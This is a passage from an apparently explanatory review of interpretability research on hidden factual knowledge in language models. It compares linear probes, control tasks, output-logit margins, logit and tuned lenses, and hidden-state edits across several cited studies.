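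They tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions each, covering the same four relations as the training questions. They left out capitals because there are only about 200, which makes them too easy to guess. For each question, they collected a greedy answer and 1,000 samples, and added the correct answer if it was not among them. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model judged which answers were correct.

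Gekhman and colleagues compared the probe with three scores based on output probabilities: the probability of the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True), the probability that the model would label the answer correct when asked. The probe had a higher average K than all three in each of the 12 combinations of model and relation. Its average advantage over the best of the three was 40%, with 14% in Llama, 48% in Mistral and 57% in Gemma. P(True) was the best output score throughout, so asking a model to check an answer can recover some of what it fails to produce.

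In one example, Gemma was asked which company made the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and the model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. Output probability ordered three of eight pairs correctly, P(True) five and the probe all eight. But the probe's scores did not show confidence in either correct answer. Its highest score was 0.465, for "Volvo Buses", and it gave "Volvo" 0.080, so a cutoff of 0.5 would have rejected every answer.

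When Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples, average accuracy rose from 21.2% under greedy decoding to 23.7%. Gemma had the largest gap in K but gained only one percentage point. The probe has to rank a correct answer first to choose correctly, while K also measures how well it orders answers further down the list. The 40% gap therefore doesn't mean that 40% of errors hide a correct answer, or that a probe can fix them.

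### Answers missing from 1,000 samples

For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 samples was correct. For these, Gekhman and colleagues added the correct answer to the list and scored it with the probe. In 9% of all questions, the probe ranked this added answer above every wrong one. The share fell to 7.2% when they also required the answer to have a probability below 0.01.

The probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one for 9 of the 56 questions with no correct sample, or about 16%. Luck is unlikely to explain this. For the questions about spouses, the judge graded about 311,000 wrong answers, or more than 200 per question, and a random score would rank one correct answer above 200 wrong ones about 0.5% of the time. For the other 47 questions, the probe ranked at least one wrong answer above the correct one.

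The probe's average accuracy would be 32.0% if its list of candidate answers always included the correct one. This would require using the answer key to add correct answers that the model didn't supply.

Gekhman and colleagues suggest that post-training may be a cause. It could concentrate probability on one answer and make other plausible answers much less likely, while leaving evidence of whether they are correct in the hidden states. Orgad and colleagues' results give this idea only mixed support. Overall on TriviaQA, choosing answers with the probe beat choosing the most frequent answer in both instruction-tuned models but in neither base model. But on arithmetic problems, and on questions about which person a pronoun refers to, the probe clearly did better in both base models.

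### Recognizing an answer is not retrieving it

A high probe score for a supplied answer suggests that the model's parameters link that answer to the question, but it doesn't show that the model retrieved the answer when it got the question wrong.

In the usual account of recall, a model can retrieve facts about Blaenavon once the name appears in the text. It can then compare those facts, including that Blaenavon is a World Heritage Site, with the question about the Welsh town. When the model sees only the question, it has no name to start from. This fits Calderon and colleagues' finding that reversed questions were harder only when models had to produce the answer.

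The sampling experiment leaves the same doubt. Mistral 7B Instruct produced "Blaenavon" once in 30 tries, so it can retrieve the name. But the probe read the hidden state only from that response. The other 29 responses contained "Caerleon", and the probe's score doesn't show whether "Blaenavon" was present in any form when the model was about to print "Caerleon".

For this reason, a probe ranking the correct answer first is not enough to show that the model dropped that answer. To show this, a researcher has to read the answer from a hidden state at a position before it appears in the text, as with the lenses. A probe that predicts the answer from the state at the end of the question can also do this, but the probes of Orgad and colleagues and Gekhman and colleagues judge answers already in the text.

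Rejecting a wrong answer is even weaker evidence that a model knows the right one. A model may encode that Albuquerque is not a state capital without encoding which city is New Mexico's capital. Gekhman and colleagues make this point about earlier studies that used probes to classify single statements as true or false. Their own method ranks the correct answer against many wrong answers of the same type that are plausible under the model, so rejecting a few obvious errors is less likely to be enough.

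### What the probe may have learned instead

A probe with enough capacity can learn a task from its training labels even if the hidden states don't represent the property in question. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a way to measure this. They trained probes to predict a word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an older language model. For comparison, they created a control task in which each word in the vocabulary had a randomly chosen part of speech that stayed the same in every sentence. Because the labels are arbitrary, a probe can learn them only by memorizing which word has which label. The difference between the two results is the probe's selectivity:

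selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units did no better on the real task, at 97.3%, but reached 92.8% on the control task. Its selectivity was only 4.5 points, so its high accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that when selectivity is low, we can't tell whether the probe relied on the information being tested for or on something else, so low selectivity doesn't prove that the information is missing.

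The original control task doesn't fit factual answers well. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) notes that it suits properties of single words and that its use for whole sentences is less clear. Whether "Santa Fe" is correct depends on the question as well as the name. According to *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), the best strategy for a control task is to memorize the words and guess the most common label for any new one. So if no name in the test set appears in training and both labels are equally common, every probe would score about 50% on the control task, and the control couldn't distinguish between them.

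A better control tests for the shortcut the researcher suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One of the paper's controls shuffles the success labels among states at the same position. This preserves the success rate at each position but breaks the link between each state and its result. On average, the real probes beat this control by 0.284 in AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and by 0.263 for Qwen2.5 7B.

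For factual questions, a researcher could shuffle the "correct" and "wrong" labels among the answers to each question. The probe that only distinguishes easy questions from hard ones would have an AUC of 0.90 with both the real and the shuffled labels, so its selectivity would be zero. A probe that can tell right answers from wrong ones should do much worse on the shuffled labels. K avoids the same problem by comparing only answers to the same question.

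### Decodable information and used information

A selective probe can still decode information that the model doesn't use, which Belinkov calls a main limitation of probing. The probe is a separate classifier trained after the model, so its accuracy measures what the hidden state contains, not how the later layers use it. Suppose one coordinate of the hidden state is 1 after a correct answer and −1 after a wrong one, but no later layer uses it and neither does the unembedding. A probe could classify every answer correctly from that coordinate, yet deleting it would leave the model's output unchanged.

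Belinkov describes an experiment with this kind of mismatch. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data in which a certain property never varied, so it couldn't help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' hidden states.

To find out whether a model uses a signal, a researcher has to change the signal and measure the effect on the output. Ferrando and colleagues did this for familiarity. Strengthening the "unknown" direction made attribute-extracting heads attend less to the subject and led the chat model to refuse nearly every question about unknown subjects. The added vector was about twice as large as the hidden state, so this result alone could reflect an unnaturally large change. But when they removed the direction from the model's weights, refusals fell sharply, which suggests that the model also relies on it normally.

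The familiarity signal can therefore be decoded, and models use it, but it doesn't indicate which answer is right. The probes of Orgad and colleagues and Gekhman and colleagues help identify the right answer, but neither team altered the direction its probe had learned, so their results don't show whether the models use that information when they choose what to output.

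## Comparing probes with the model's own output scores

The printed answer shows only the model's top choice, and the scores behind it may already contain much of the information a probe uses. A probe can therefore outperform the printed answer without finding information that exists only in the hidden states. Researchers have to compare the probe with the scores to measure how much of its advantage requires access to hidden states. The scores account for most of the advantage on yes-no questions, but the evidence is more mixed for open factual questions.

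### A model that always answers yes

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave small models some premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed, YES or NO. The test had 600 arguments, built from 30 logical structures and 20 topics. Each argument appeared once with its true conclusion and once with a false one that differed by a single change in meaning, usually a negation.

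Qwen3-0.6B answered YES all 1,200 times, so it scored 50%. A linear probe on its hidden states separated true conclusions from false ones with an AUC of 0.964. Villuri and colleagues tested the probe on each of the 30 argument structures after training it on the other 29, so it couldn't succeed by memorizing a particular form of argument.

They then looked at the model's own scores for the two answers:

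m = z_YES − z_NO

This margin needs no training and no access to the middle layers, yet it ranked true conclusions above false ones with an AUC of 0.887. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the margin's improvement over guessing was about five sixths as large as the probe's.

Better access may not account for all of the remaining 0.076, because the probe was also trained on labelled examples and the margin wasn't. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) shows how much this can matter. It compared a probe with a baseline fitted to the entropy of the model's output (a measure of its uncertainty), using each to predict when the model's answers to physics questions would be sensitive to shortcuts. The fitted baseline had an AUC of 0.727. The probe's AUC was 0.033 higher, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.074 to 0.141. The paper recommends this kind of fitted comparison as the default.

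Much of the signal in the logic test was also unrelated to logic. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, a probe still reached 0.817 from the conclusion alone, because a negated sentence often sounds implausible. The premises mattered a lot only when the false conclusion used the same words as the true one with their roles swapped. In that case, the probe reached 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them. The equivalent check for factual recall is to score "Santa Fe" with the question removed, which shows how much of the score comes from the name.

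### Moving the threshold

A model that has to choose between the two tokens prints YES whenever m is above zero. In Qwen3-0.6B, m was above zero on every trial. Villuri and colleagues measure the problem as an offset:

offset = mean of m / standard deviation of m

The offset was 4.6, so even a margin four standard deviations below the average would still have produced a YES.

Suppose a true conclusion has a margin of 3.5 and a false one has 2.5. The model answers YES to both, although it scores the true one higher. If it answered YES only when the margin was above 3, it would get both right. Villuri and colleagues fitted a single threshold on 29 structures at a time and tested it on the remaining one. The threshold was about 2.93, and accuracy rose from 50.0% to 81.0%.

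The margin's own ranking explains why accuracy stopped there. If the margins of true and false conclusions follow two normal distributions with the same spread, whose centres are d standard deviations apart, then

AUC = Φ(d/√2) and best accuracy = Φ(d/2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. Villuri and colleagues measured d as 1.72. The formulas then give an AUC of 0.888 and an accuracy of 80.5%, close to the observed values. A single threshold therefore recovered nearly everything it could, and any further gain would need a better ranking.

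Setting the threshold at the median margin worked just as well and needed no labelled examples, though it relied on knowing that half the conclusions were true. Estimating the offset from prompts with meaningless placeholders gave only 55.9% accuracy. A threshold fitted to one wording of the question gave between 63% and 83% accuracy on other wordings, so it should be refitted for each wording.

Four worked examples had much the same effect as the fitted threshold. They moved the offset from 4.64 to 0.01 and raised accuracy to 81.9%, while the margin's AUC barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.893. The order of individual trials changed somewhat (the rank correlation was 0.79), but most of the improvement came from shifting the margins so that they fell on both sides of zero. Letting the model reason for up to 2,048 tokens raised accuracy further, to 90.2%, probably because the extra tokens let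 it do more computation.

The offset occurs across different prompts. Villuri and colleagues tested five models on 90 combinations of wording, meaningful answer words and option order. Accuracy fell steadily as the offset grew, with a rank correlation of −0.93, while the margin's AUC varied much less. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some current models lean strongly towards yes and others towards no.

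### Telling three failures apart

When a model's answers are no better than chance, Villuri and colleagues use the two AUCs to decide what went wrong:

| Diagnosis | Margin AUC | Probe AUC | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The threshold is in the wrong place | high | high | correcting one number |
| The output scores miss a signal in the hidden states | near 0.5 | high | access to the hidden states |
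| The probe finds no signal | low | low | neither |

More than one problem can affect the same model. Qwen3-0.6B's main problem on the logic test was a misplaced threshold, but the probe outperformed the output scores, which suggests that the scores also lacked a little of the information in the model's internal states.

In a second task, the prompt described an ant's moves on a grid and proposed a final position, and the model had to say whether the position was right. The false positions were the true endpoints of other paths, so the model couldn't identify them from the position alone. Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. For paths of four to six moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581, so there was almost no signal to recover, at least none that a linear probe could find. For two or three moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.587 and the probe 0.704. The probe's lead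 was larger here than on the logic test, which shows that output scores don't always capture most of the signal.

A fourth pattern appeared when the answers were arbitrary letters, with "B" for a conclusion that followed and "A" for one that didn't. With one order of the options, Qwen3-4B's margin had an AUC of 0.03, meaning that it ranked the conclusions almost perfectly backwards, which no choice of threshold can correct. Villuri and colleagues attribute the reversal to the model attaching the letters to the wrong meanings.

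### What changes with size

The probe's lead nearly disappeared in the larger Qwen3 models:

| Measure | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free-form replies | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, choosing between YES and NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| Margin AUC | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Probe AUC | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
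| Probe's lead | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

The drop in free-form accuracy at 8B has a different cause from the failure at 0.6B. In 113 of the 1,200 replies, the model printed neither YES nor NO, and Villuri and colleagues counted those replies as wrong. Restricting the model to the two answers worked as well as the fitted threshold, which they present as a repair here too. The problem is the yes-no version of the non-answer token, and the remedy is to fix the answer format.

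At 4B, the probe's overall accuracy was 95.0%, compared with the model's 93.2%. The probe gave the right verdict on 52 (63.4%) of the 82 trials the model got wrong. Given the small difference in overall accuracy, it must also have been wrong on about 30 trials that the model got right. Replacing the model's answers with the probe's would therefore fix some errors and introduce others.

### Baselines that read the text

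A probe can also look impressive if researchers don't check how well the visible text alone predicts correctness. Villuri and colleagues asked models to write conclusions rather than judge them, then tried to predict which conclusions were correct. They compared probes with a classifier that used ten features of the visible answer, such as its length, format and completeness. When they labelled answers by matching keywords, the two methods did about equally well on new data, with AUCs of 0.856 for the probes and 0.870 for the text classifier.

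Keyword matching was a poor way to label the answers because it partly depends on the same surface features. When two stronger language models judged the answers instead, the share counted as correct fell from 15.7% to 5.5%. With these stricter labels, the text features reached 0.947 and the probe reached 0.818 for the 4-billion-parameter model. The models often failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, which a classifier can detect without any information about the argument.

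*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) compared a probe with several readers of the same text. Kirin used Ouro-RLTT, a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs its 48 layers four times for each token. The model answered synthetic logic questions, and the probe used its hidden states over the first 48 tokens of reasoning to predict whether the eventual answer would be correct. Kirin kept only responses in which a detector found no stated answer within those 48 tokens. An earlier version of the test had cut the text at the final-answer line, but in 56% of a later sample the model had stated the correct conclusion before that line.

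| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| The model's confidence in the tokens it wrote | 0.515 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned to read the text | 0.552 |
| Word-frequency classifier on the text | 0.641 |
| Probe on the hidden states | 0.758 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large, fine-tuned to read the text | 0.770 |

The probe on the hidden states clearly outperformed simple features of the text, but DeBERTa, a fine-tuned language model, did about as well as the probe when given the same text. The similarity between the two depends on how the responses are labelled. When Kirin labelled each response by its first final answer instead of its last, DeBERTa's AUC fell to 0.523 and the probe's rose to 0.777.

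Question difficulty explained part of the probe's success. On 1,164 new questions, the probe had an AUC of 0.683, compared with 0.681 for token confidence combined with facts about the question, such as the length of the proof. Using both raised the AUC to 0.734, but the interval for that gain included zero. To rule out difficulty, Kirin compared correct and wrong responses to the same question. The probe scored the correct response higher in 74% of 73 pairs, and the word-frequency classifier did so in 75%. Across a larger set of pairs, the probe succeeded mainly where the wrong response would reach its answer sooner, so it may have detected that the model would answer too soon.

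These results apply most directly to long responses. Short answers like "Albuquerque" and "Santa Fe" are both complete and well formed, so the text contains few signs of an error. Gekhman and colleagues' probe beat classifiers given only the words, so factual probes don't always fail this control, but Villuri and colleagues' warning is a good reason to run it.

### Separate directions for knowledge and prediction

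The best evidence for a gap between knowledge and prediction inside the network comes from multiple-choice questions. Park, Pyun and Jo trained two linear probes on the same hidden state at the end of the prompt (*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, ICML 2026). A knowledge probe predicted the correct option, and a prediction probe predicted the option the model would choose. Each probe has one weight vector per option, and together these vectors define a small subspace of the hidden state. The two probes would give similar scores if the model chose whichever option its hidden state marked as correct, but on some benchmarks the scores differed considerably.

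The table shows the model's accuracy and the knowledge probe's lead in percentage points on five of the 11 benchmarks. BBQ-Age tests for stereotypes about age, and the three benchmarks below it test academic knowledge.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5 7B | Probe's lead | Llama 3.1 8B | Probe's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 58.8% | 21.3 | 56.7% | 19.6 |
| BBQ-Age | 83.2% | 9.3 | 59.9% | 29.3 |
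| MMLU Humanities | 59.9% | 2.6 | 58.6% | 3.4 |
| MMLU STEM | 65.2% | 0.2 | 54.7% | 0.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 90.9% | 0.0 | 85.0% | 0.2 |

A preference for one option letter is unlikely to explain the large gaps. Park and colleagues tried 32 prompt formats for each benchmark, kept the one that gave the most balanced choices, and presented each question with its options in several orders. But balancing the letters doesn't remove a bias against a type of answer. On BBQ, where "undetermined" is often correct, Qwen2.5 7B chose it in 13% to 27% of cases, while the knowledge probes chose it in 38% to 51%. A single correction in favour of "undetermined" might close part of that gap, but none of the methods Park and colleagues compared fits a correction to the output scores.

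They did test whether the prediction subspace affects the output. Their method, KAPPA, finds the smallest change to the hidden state h that makes the prediction probe's scores match the knowledge probe's:

minimize ‖h′ − h‖² subject to W_pred·h′ + b_pred = W_know·h + b_know

Here h′ is the new state, and W and b are each probe's weights and constants. In the experiments, the knowledge scores were also multiplied by 10 or 30 to strengthen the effect. KAPPA raised Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 56.7% to as much as 73.5%, so changing the prediction subspace changes the model's choice.

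An accuracy gain from KAPPA is better evidence about the prediction subspace than about the knowledge subspace. KAPPA takes the option the probe scores highest and writes it into the prediction subspace, the part of the state that controls the output. Accuracy should therefore rise whenever the probe is more accurate than the model, whether or not the model would have used the information the probe found.

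TruthfulQA is also a questionable test of knowledge. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) reported that simple rules could in theory score 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without using the question. The knowledge probe scored 80.1% in Qwen2.5 7B. Park and colleagues reduced each question to four options, so the same rules may not work as well on their version. Their probe could still have learned similar patterns from the training questions.

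The academic benchmarks are the closest match to factual recall, and the gap on them was small or absent. KAPPA's effect on free-form answers was also small. When Park and colleagues removed the answer options, KAPPA raised Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 41.7% to 44.2%.

### What carries over to open recall

Yes-no logic checks differ from open factual recall. In a logic check, the prompt contains the conclusion and all the premises needed to judge it, and the model chooses between two answers. To name New Mexico's capital, the model has to retrieve a fact from its parameters and rank "Santa" above every other token in its vocabulary.

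The comparison with the yes-no margin also applies to checking facts. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, asked four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters whether proposed answers to medical exam questions were correct. Their probe beat two measures of the model's uncertainty by 0.06 to 0.11 AUC, but it only matched the probability the model gave to "Yes" rather than "No". That probability is 1 / (1 + exp(−m)), where m is the margin, so it ranks answers in the same order as the margin.

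But a misplaced threshold can't explain every result on factual questions. Gekhman and colleagues' 40% gap compares how well the probe and the output scores rank answers to the same question. If a model is biased towards yes by the same amount for every candidate, the order of its scores doesn't change. Villuri and colleagues say that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already in the output logits. That fits their logic test, but moving a threshold would not remove the 40% gap.

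When the model has to produce the answer itself, there may be no single number to correct. The output depends on the selection margin, which is the gap between the correct token's score and its strongest rival's, and that rival changes from question to question. Lowering the score of "Albuquerque" might fix the answer for New Mexico, but it would not help a model that gives Stockholm as the capital of Finland.

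Non-answer tokens are the exception, because the same few can score highest on many questions. Lowering the score of "the" by a fixed amount would be much like moving the threshold for YES. Tao and colleagues' filter for tokens such as "unsure" did something similar, but the small models gained only a few percentage points from it, compared with the 31 that Qwen3-0.6B gained from a new threshold.

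Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, found that discouraging refusals recovered few correct answers. Kazei took 30 questions that Qwen3-1.7B had refused to answer and shifted its hidden state away from refusing. At the strongest setting, 77% of the responses were wrong answers and 17% were still refusals, which leaves two correct answers. The model had refused only questions labelled as about events after its training cutoff, so there were probably few correct answers to recover, but the result still shows that a model can stop refusing without being able to answer correctly.

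Kazei also compared probes with text baselines on open factual questions. The probes used the hidden state at the end of the question to predict whether the model would answer correctly. On PopQA, the probe for Llama 3.2 3B was 24.9 percentage points more accurate than the best baseline that used only the question. The lead was 4.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 5.8 for Qwen3-4B, so model size doesn't explain the difference. Refusals explain only a little of it, since the probe's lead for Llama was still 20.8 points without them.

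The result for Llama is strong evidence that its hidden state carries information that a simple reading of the question doesn't provide. But the baselines didn't include the model's own output scores, so we can't tell how much of the lead depended on access to the model's internal states. Some of the lead may also come from a signal that the subject is familiar. A classifier can't easily get that signal from the question's text, and the signal wouldn't identify the right answer.

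### When the output score is too low

An output score can also be too low because different names for the same answer split its probability, which Holtzman and colleagues call surface-form competition. In one of their examples, GPT-3 is asked for the most populous nation in North America. It correctly scores "USA" above "Canada", but if the option reads "U.S. of A." instead, it scores "Canada" higher. A probe trained on whole answers might score both names for the United States highly. The probe would then seem to have detected knowledge that the output score missed, when the only problem was an unusual spelling.

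Holtzman and colleagues tested their correction, which divides an answer's probability by its probability without the question, on 16 sets of multiple-choice questions. In GPT-2 and GPT-3 models with up to 6.7 billion parameters, it gave the best or joint-best accuracy on 69% to 87% of the sets they compared. To check that competition between different wordings of an answer was the cause, they reversed questions about cause and effect. For a question about why a bar closed, they scored "the bar closed" after each possible reason, "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM", instead of scoring the reasons themselves. The model then scored the same words both times, so different wordings could not compete.

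All the scoring methods that used the premise tied on the reversed questions, because dividing both scores by the same number can't change which is higher. Holtzman and colleagues take the tie as support for their explanation, but it would occur even if they were wrong. It is more informative to compare plain scoring before and after the questions were reversed. Among the six models with up to 6.7 billion parameters, plain scoring improved by 1 to 4 points in four, stayed the same in one and fell slightly in one. In the 2.7-billion-parameter model, the correction added 6 points but reversing the questions added none, so the correction may have worked by removing a preference for common phrases.

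Worked examples can also reduce this problem. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* reports that when the prompt included the answer options and two examples, competing names could have changed at most 5% of the predictions of instruction-tuned models with 11 billion or more parameters. But a better-understood format doesn't guarantee better answers, since listing the options lowered accuracy in some base models, including one with about 6.7 billion parameters.

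For open recall, a fair output baseline should add up the probabilities of all the accepted names. Another option is to ask about each candidate separately ("Is Santa Fe the capital of New Mexico?") and use the yes-no margin. This scores every candidate on the same two words, so a rare name no longer loses probability to a common one. Gekhman and colleagues' probe also beat a score of this kind, so competition between names is unlikely to explain its whole advantage.

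## Testing why a readable answer was not selected

When a model outputs the wrong city, the right one may still have ranked above other cities at an intermediate layer. To find out why that answer didn't reach the output, a researcher has to measure the intermediate ranking and the final output separately, then change something inside the model and see whether the output changes. Ruscio and Thompson do this for factual questions in *On the Tip of the Tongue*. Correct answers were readable in many of the failures they studied, and several kinds of edit led the model to output them. But the edit that recovered the most answers is poor evidence that the model had stored them.

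### Reading against decoys from the same relation

Ruscio and Thompson tested eight main models from the Llama, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on 500 PopQA questions. They then repeated the study on five Qwen3 base models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Each prompt included three worked examples. The researchers counted a failure when the first token of the answer's main name did not rank first among "content tokens", meaning tokens with at least one letter or digit. This definition excludes commas but includes words such as "the". In 3% to 7% of the failures, the model began with the first token of another accepted name, so some of these may not have been errors.

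The test compares each question's correct answer with up to eight decoys, which are answers to other questions about the same relation. It scores every candidate at each layer between 40% and 90% of the network's depth and keeps the candidate's best score. The correct answer counts as readable if its best score beats every decoy's best score, even if the scores come from different layers. With eight decoys, random scores would put the correct answer first one time in nine, or 11%.

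The three reading methods were the logit lens, a version of the tuned lens and a trained probe. The probe converts the hidden state and a candidate token's embedding into 128 numbers each and scores how well the two sets match. It reads the state at the end of the prompt, before any answer appears in the text, so it avoids the main problem with probes that judge a supplied answer. The control was the same probe trained on labels that marked a randomly chosen candidate as correct for each question.

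The table shows the percentage of failures in which the correct answer was readable, for the six base models among the main eight:

| Model | Logit lens | Probe | Tuned lens | All three methods | Random-label probe | Number of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 27.2 | 28.1 | 38.5 | 10.4 | 13.9 | 423 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 41.8 | 27.2 | 41.5 | 14.9 | 13.3 | 383 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.0 | 30.2 | 42.5 | 13.4 | 12.6 | 358 |
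| Qwen2.5 3B | 23.2 | 30.8 | 33.3 | 9.8 | 11.2 | 409 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25.8 | 29.3 | 40.2 | 12.2 | 14.9 | 403 |
| Mistral 7B | 38.5 | 30.6 | 41.7 | 16.0 | 10.0 | 369 |

The random-label probe stayed close to the 11% expected by chance. The real probe beat it by 14 to 21 percentage points in every main model, so chance alone doesn't explain the readings, but it does inflate them. If one in eight failures with no real signal counts as readable by chance, a readable share of 30% means that about 20% of failures carry a real signal.

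Part of that advantage could come from how common some answers are. A probe trained on real labels can learn which answers are often correct, such as "politician" for questions about occupations, but a probe trained on random labels can't. Running the probe on the same candidates with the subject removed from the question would show how much of the advantage comes from common answers.

The three methods disagreed widely. In Llama 3.1 8B, each method flagged 30% to 43% of the failures, but only 13.4% were flagged by all three. If the methods were unrelated, all three would have flagged about 5%, so they do detect something in common. Still, whether the answer to a particular question counts as readable depends heavily on the method, and Ruscio and Thompson report their later results separately for each one.

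Scoring above eight decoys is also much easier than coming close to being the model's output. Yeom and colleagues found that in only 2.9% to 8.8% of errors by their instruction-tuned models with up to 8 billion parameters, the correct answer had substantial first-token probability but lost to a token that begins no accepted name. They used different questions, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, but many readable answers probably score well below the token the model chooses.

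### What the margin consists of

The selection margin measures how far behind the correct answer finished. To see what an edit has to change, we can break it into parts. Let h be the final state after normalization, and let w_a and w_b be the rows of the unembedding for the correct token a and its strongest rival b. A token's logit is the dot product of its row with h, so

m = w_a · h − w_b · h

Each row has a length and a direction. Write u_a for the direction of w_a, scaled to length 1, and call s_a = u_a · h the support for the correct token. The rival's support s_b is defined in the same way. Then

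m = ‖w_a‖ s_a − ‖w_b‖ s_b

The correct token can score below a rival because its own support is low, because the rival's support is high, or because its unembedding row has a smaller norm than the rival's.

Ruscio and Thompson also split the margin in another way, using h̄, the average final state over all 500 questions:

m = (w_a − w_b) · h̄ + (w_a − w_b) · (h − h̄)

The first term is one token's advantage in score over the other on an average question, and the second is what this particular question adds. In 67% to 82% of failures, the first term favoured the wrong token. Across the vocabulary, a token's score in the average state correlated with the logarithm of its frequency (0.50 to 0.57), so common words tend to have higher scores before the particular question is taken into account.

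Some bias of this kind would appear in any collection of errors, since it is one way a wrong token can outscore the correct one. The bias alone also explains few of the failures. When Ruscio and Thompson removed the direction associated with frequency from the final state, the correct token moved into first place in only 1.7% to 5.4% of failures, compared with 0.5% to 2.1% when they removed a random component of the same size.

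### Raising the answer's support

Their main edit gives the correct token as much support as correct answers usually have when the model succeeds. They take the median support of the correct token over the model's successful answers, call it T, and change the final state to

h′ = h + (T − s_a) u_a

Since u_a has length 1, the new support is exactly T. The rival's support changes too if the two directions overlap. With c = u_a · u_b as the overlap, the new margin is

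m′ = m + (T − s_a)(‖w_a‖ − c‖w_b‖)

Suppose the question asks for the capital of Canada. "Ottawa" has a support of 10 and "Toronto" has 12. Both rows have length 1, their overlap is 0.2, and T is 15. The margin is −2, so the model prints "Toronto". The edit adds 5 to the support for "Ottawa" and 0.2 × 5 = 1 to the support for "Toronto", so "Ottawa" now leads by 15 to 13.

In the eight main models, this edit moved the correct first token to the top rank in 83.0% to 92.2% of failures. A random change of the same size did so in at most 0.6%. Setting the rival's support to the usual level for rivals in successful answers recovered only 2.6% to 7.6% of failures. Lowering the top rival doesn't help if several other tokens also rank above the correct one.

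The recovery rate depends on how much support the edit supplies. Ruscio and Thompson also set T to the 25th and 75th percentiles of support in successful answers. The table gives the percentage of failures recovered in four of the models:

| Model | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 31.9 | 83.0 | 96.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.7 | 84.9 | 94.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 80.9 | 90.7 | 97.1 |
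| Mistral 7B | 71.8 | 87.0 | 96.2 |

In the 1-billion-parameter Llama, changing the target raises the share of "repairable" failures from a third to nearly all. The 83% figure therefore depends on the target as well as the model, and it would be a mistake to quote it without naming the target.

The median edit worked much less well in the smallest Qwen3 models. It recovered 47.0% of failures at 0.6 billion parameters, 56.9% at 1.7 billion, 75.1% at 4 billion and 73.2% at 8 billion. In the remaining cases, the rival usually still scored higher after the edit. We can predict this from the formula for m′ before making the edit, and Ruscio and Thompson found that the prediction was almost never wrong. This accuracy confirms only the algebra, because the prediction can fail only if there is a tie or a third token scores highest.

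The recovery rate measures how strong the winning wrong tokens were. The edit comes after the last layer, so the only step left is scoring the tokens. A high rate means that a typical correct answer would usually have outscored the winning wrong token. In Qwen3-0.6B, about half of the winning wrong tokens scored higher than a typical correct answer would have.

An earlier version of the study got this result wrong for Qwen2.5 3B. It reported that raising the answer's support almost never helped this model, while the corrected figure is 90.7%. The program had normalized the final state twice, the same error that can make a correct answer falsely appear to lose in a logit lens plot. The top token it calculated matched the model's own in only 16% of the records checked, compared with 98% after the correction. Ruscio and Thompson also changed the prompts and the set of failures between versions,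 so the double normalization may not account for the whole difference. They withdrew their claim that models fall into two types, one limited by weak answers and the other by strong rivals.

### Why recovery doesn't show knowledge

To make an edit that raises the support for "Ottawa", the researcher has to know that the answer is Ottawa, and the same formula would work for "Oslo". The random control shows that the direction of the change matters, but not that the correct answer is easier to promote than a wrong one. To test that, the researcher would aim the same edit at a decoy and compare the two recovery rates.

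Edits repaired readable failures less often than unreadable ones, although readable failures should have been easier to repair if recovery depended on an answer that the model had already worked out. The median edit recovered 74% to 90% of readable failures, depending on the model and the reading method, compared with 83% to 92% of all failures. Ruscio and Thompson also paired each failure that was readable with the logit lens with an unreadable one that had lost by a similar margin. The readable failure recovered less often in all eight models, by 6.8 to 16.3 percentage points, and the 95% interval excluded zero in five of them.

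Part of this difference probably comes from the edit itself, which adds less support to an answer that already has more. For example, two failures can both have a margin of −2. In the unreadable one, "Ottawa" has a support of 10, as before, and the edit adds 5. In the readable one, "Ottawa" has 13 and "Toronto" has 15, so the edit adds only 2. This brings "Ottawa" to 15 and "Toronto" to 15.4, so the model still gives the wrong answer.

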